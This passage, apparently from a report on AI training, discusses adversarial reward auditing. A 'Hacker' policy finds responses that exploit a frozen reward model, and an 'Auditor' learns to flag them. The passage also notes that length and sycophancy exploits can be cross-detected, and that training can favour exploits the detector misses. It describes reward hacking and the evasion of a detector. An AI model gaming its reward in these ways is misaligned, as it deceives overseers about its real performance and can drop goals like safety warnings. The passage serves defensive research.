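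A developer can also train a policy to find the faults. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a "Hacker" policy searches for responses that exploit a frozen reward model, while an "Auditor" learns to recognise them from the reward model's internal state. The Auditor then reduces the reward for suspicious responses during ordinary training. Lamparth and colleagues report that a detector trained on length exploits also recognised sycophantic ones, and vice versa, so such a detector can sometimes catch a fault it was not trained on.

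The Auditor still learns only from the exploits that the Hacker finds. Once it helps set the reward, training also favours exploits that it fails to recognise, so a developer needs tests that are not used in training. These tests must also cover the goals that matter. The Llama experiment measured true reward by trivia accuracy, which would not have detected a missing safety warning.
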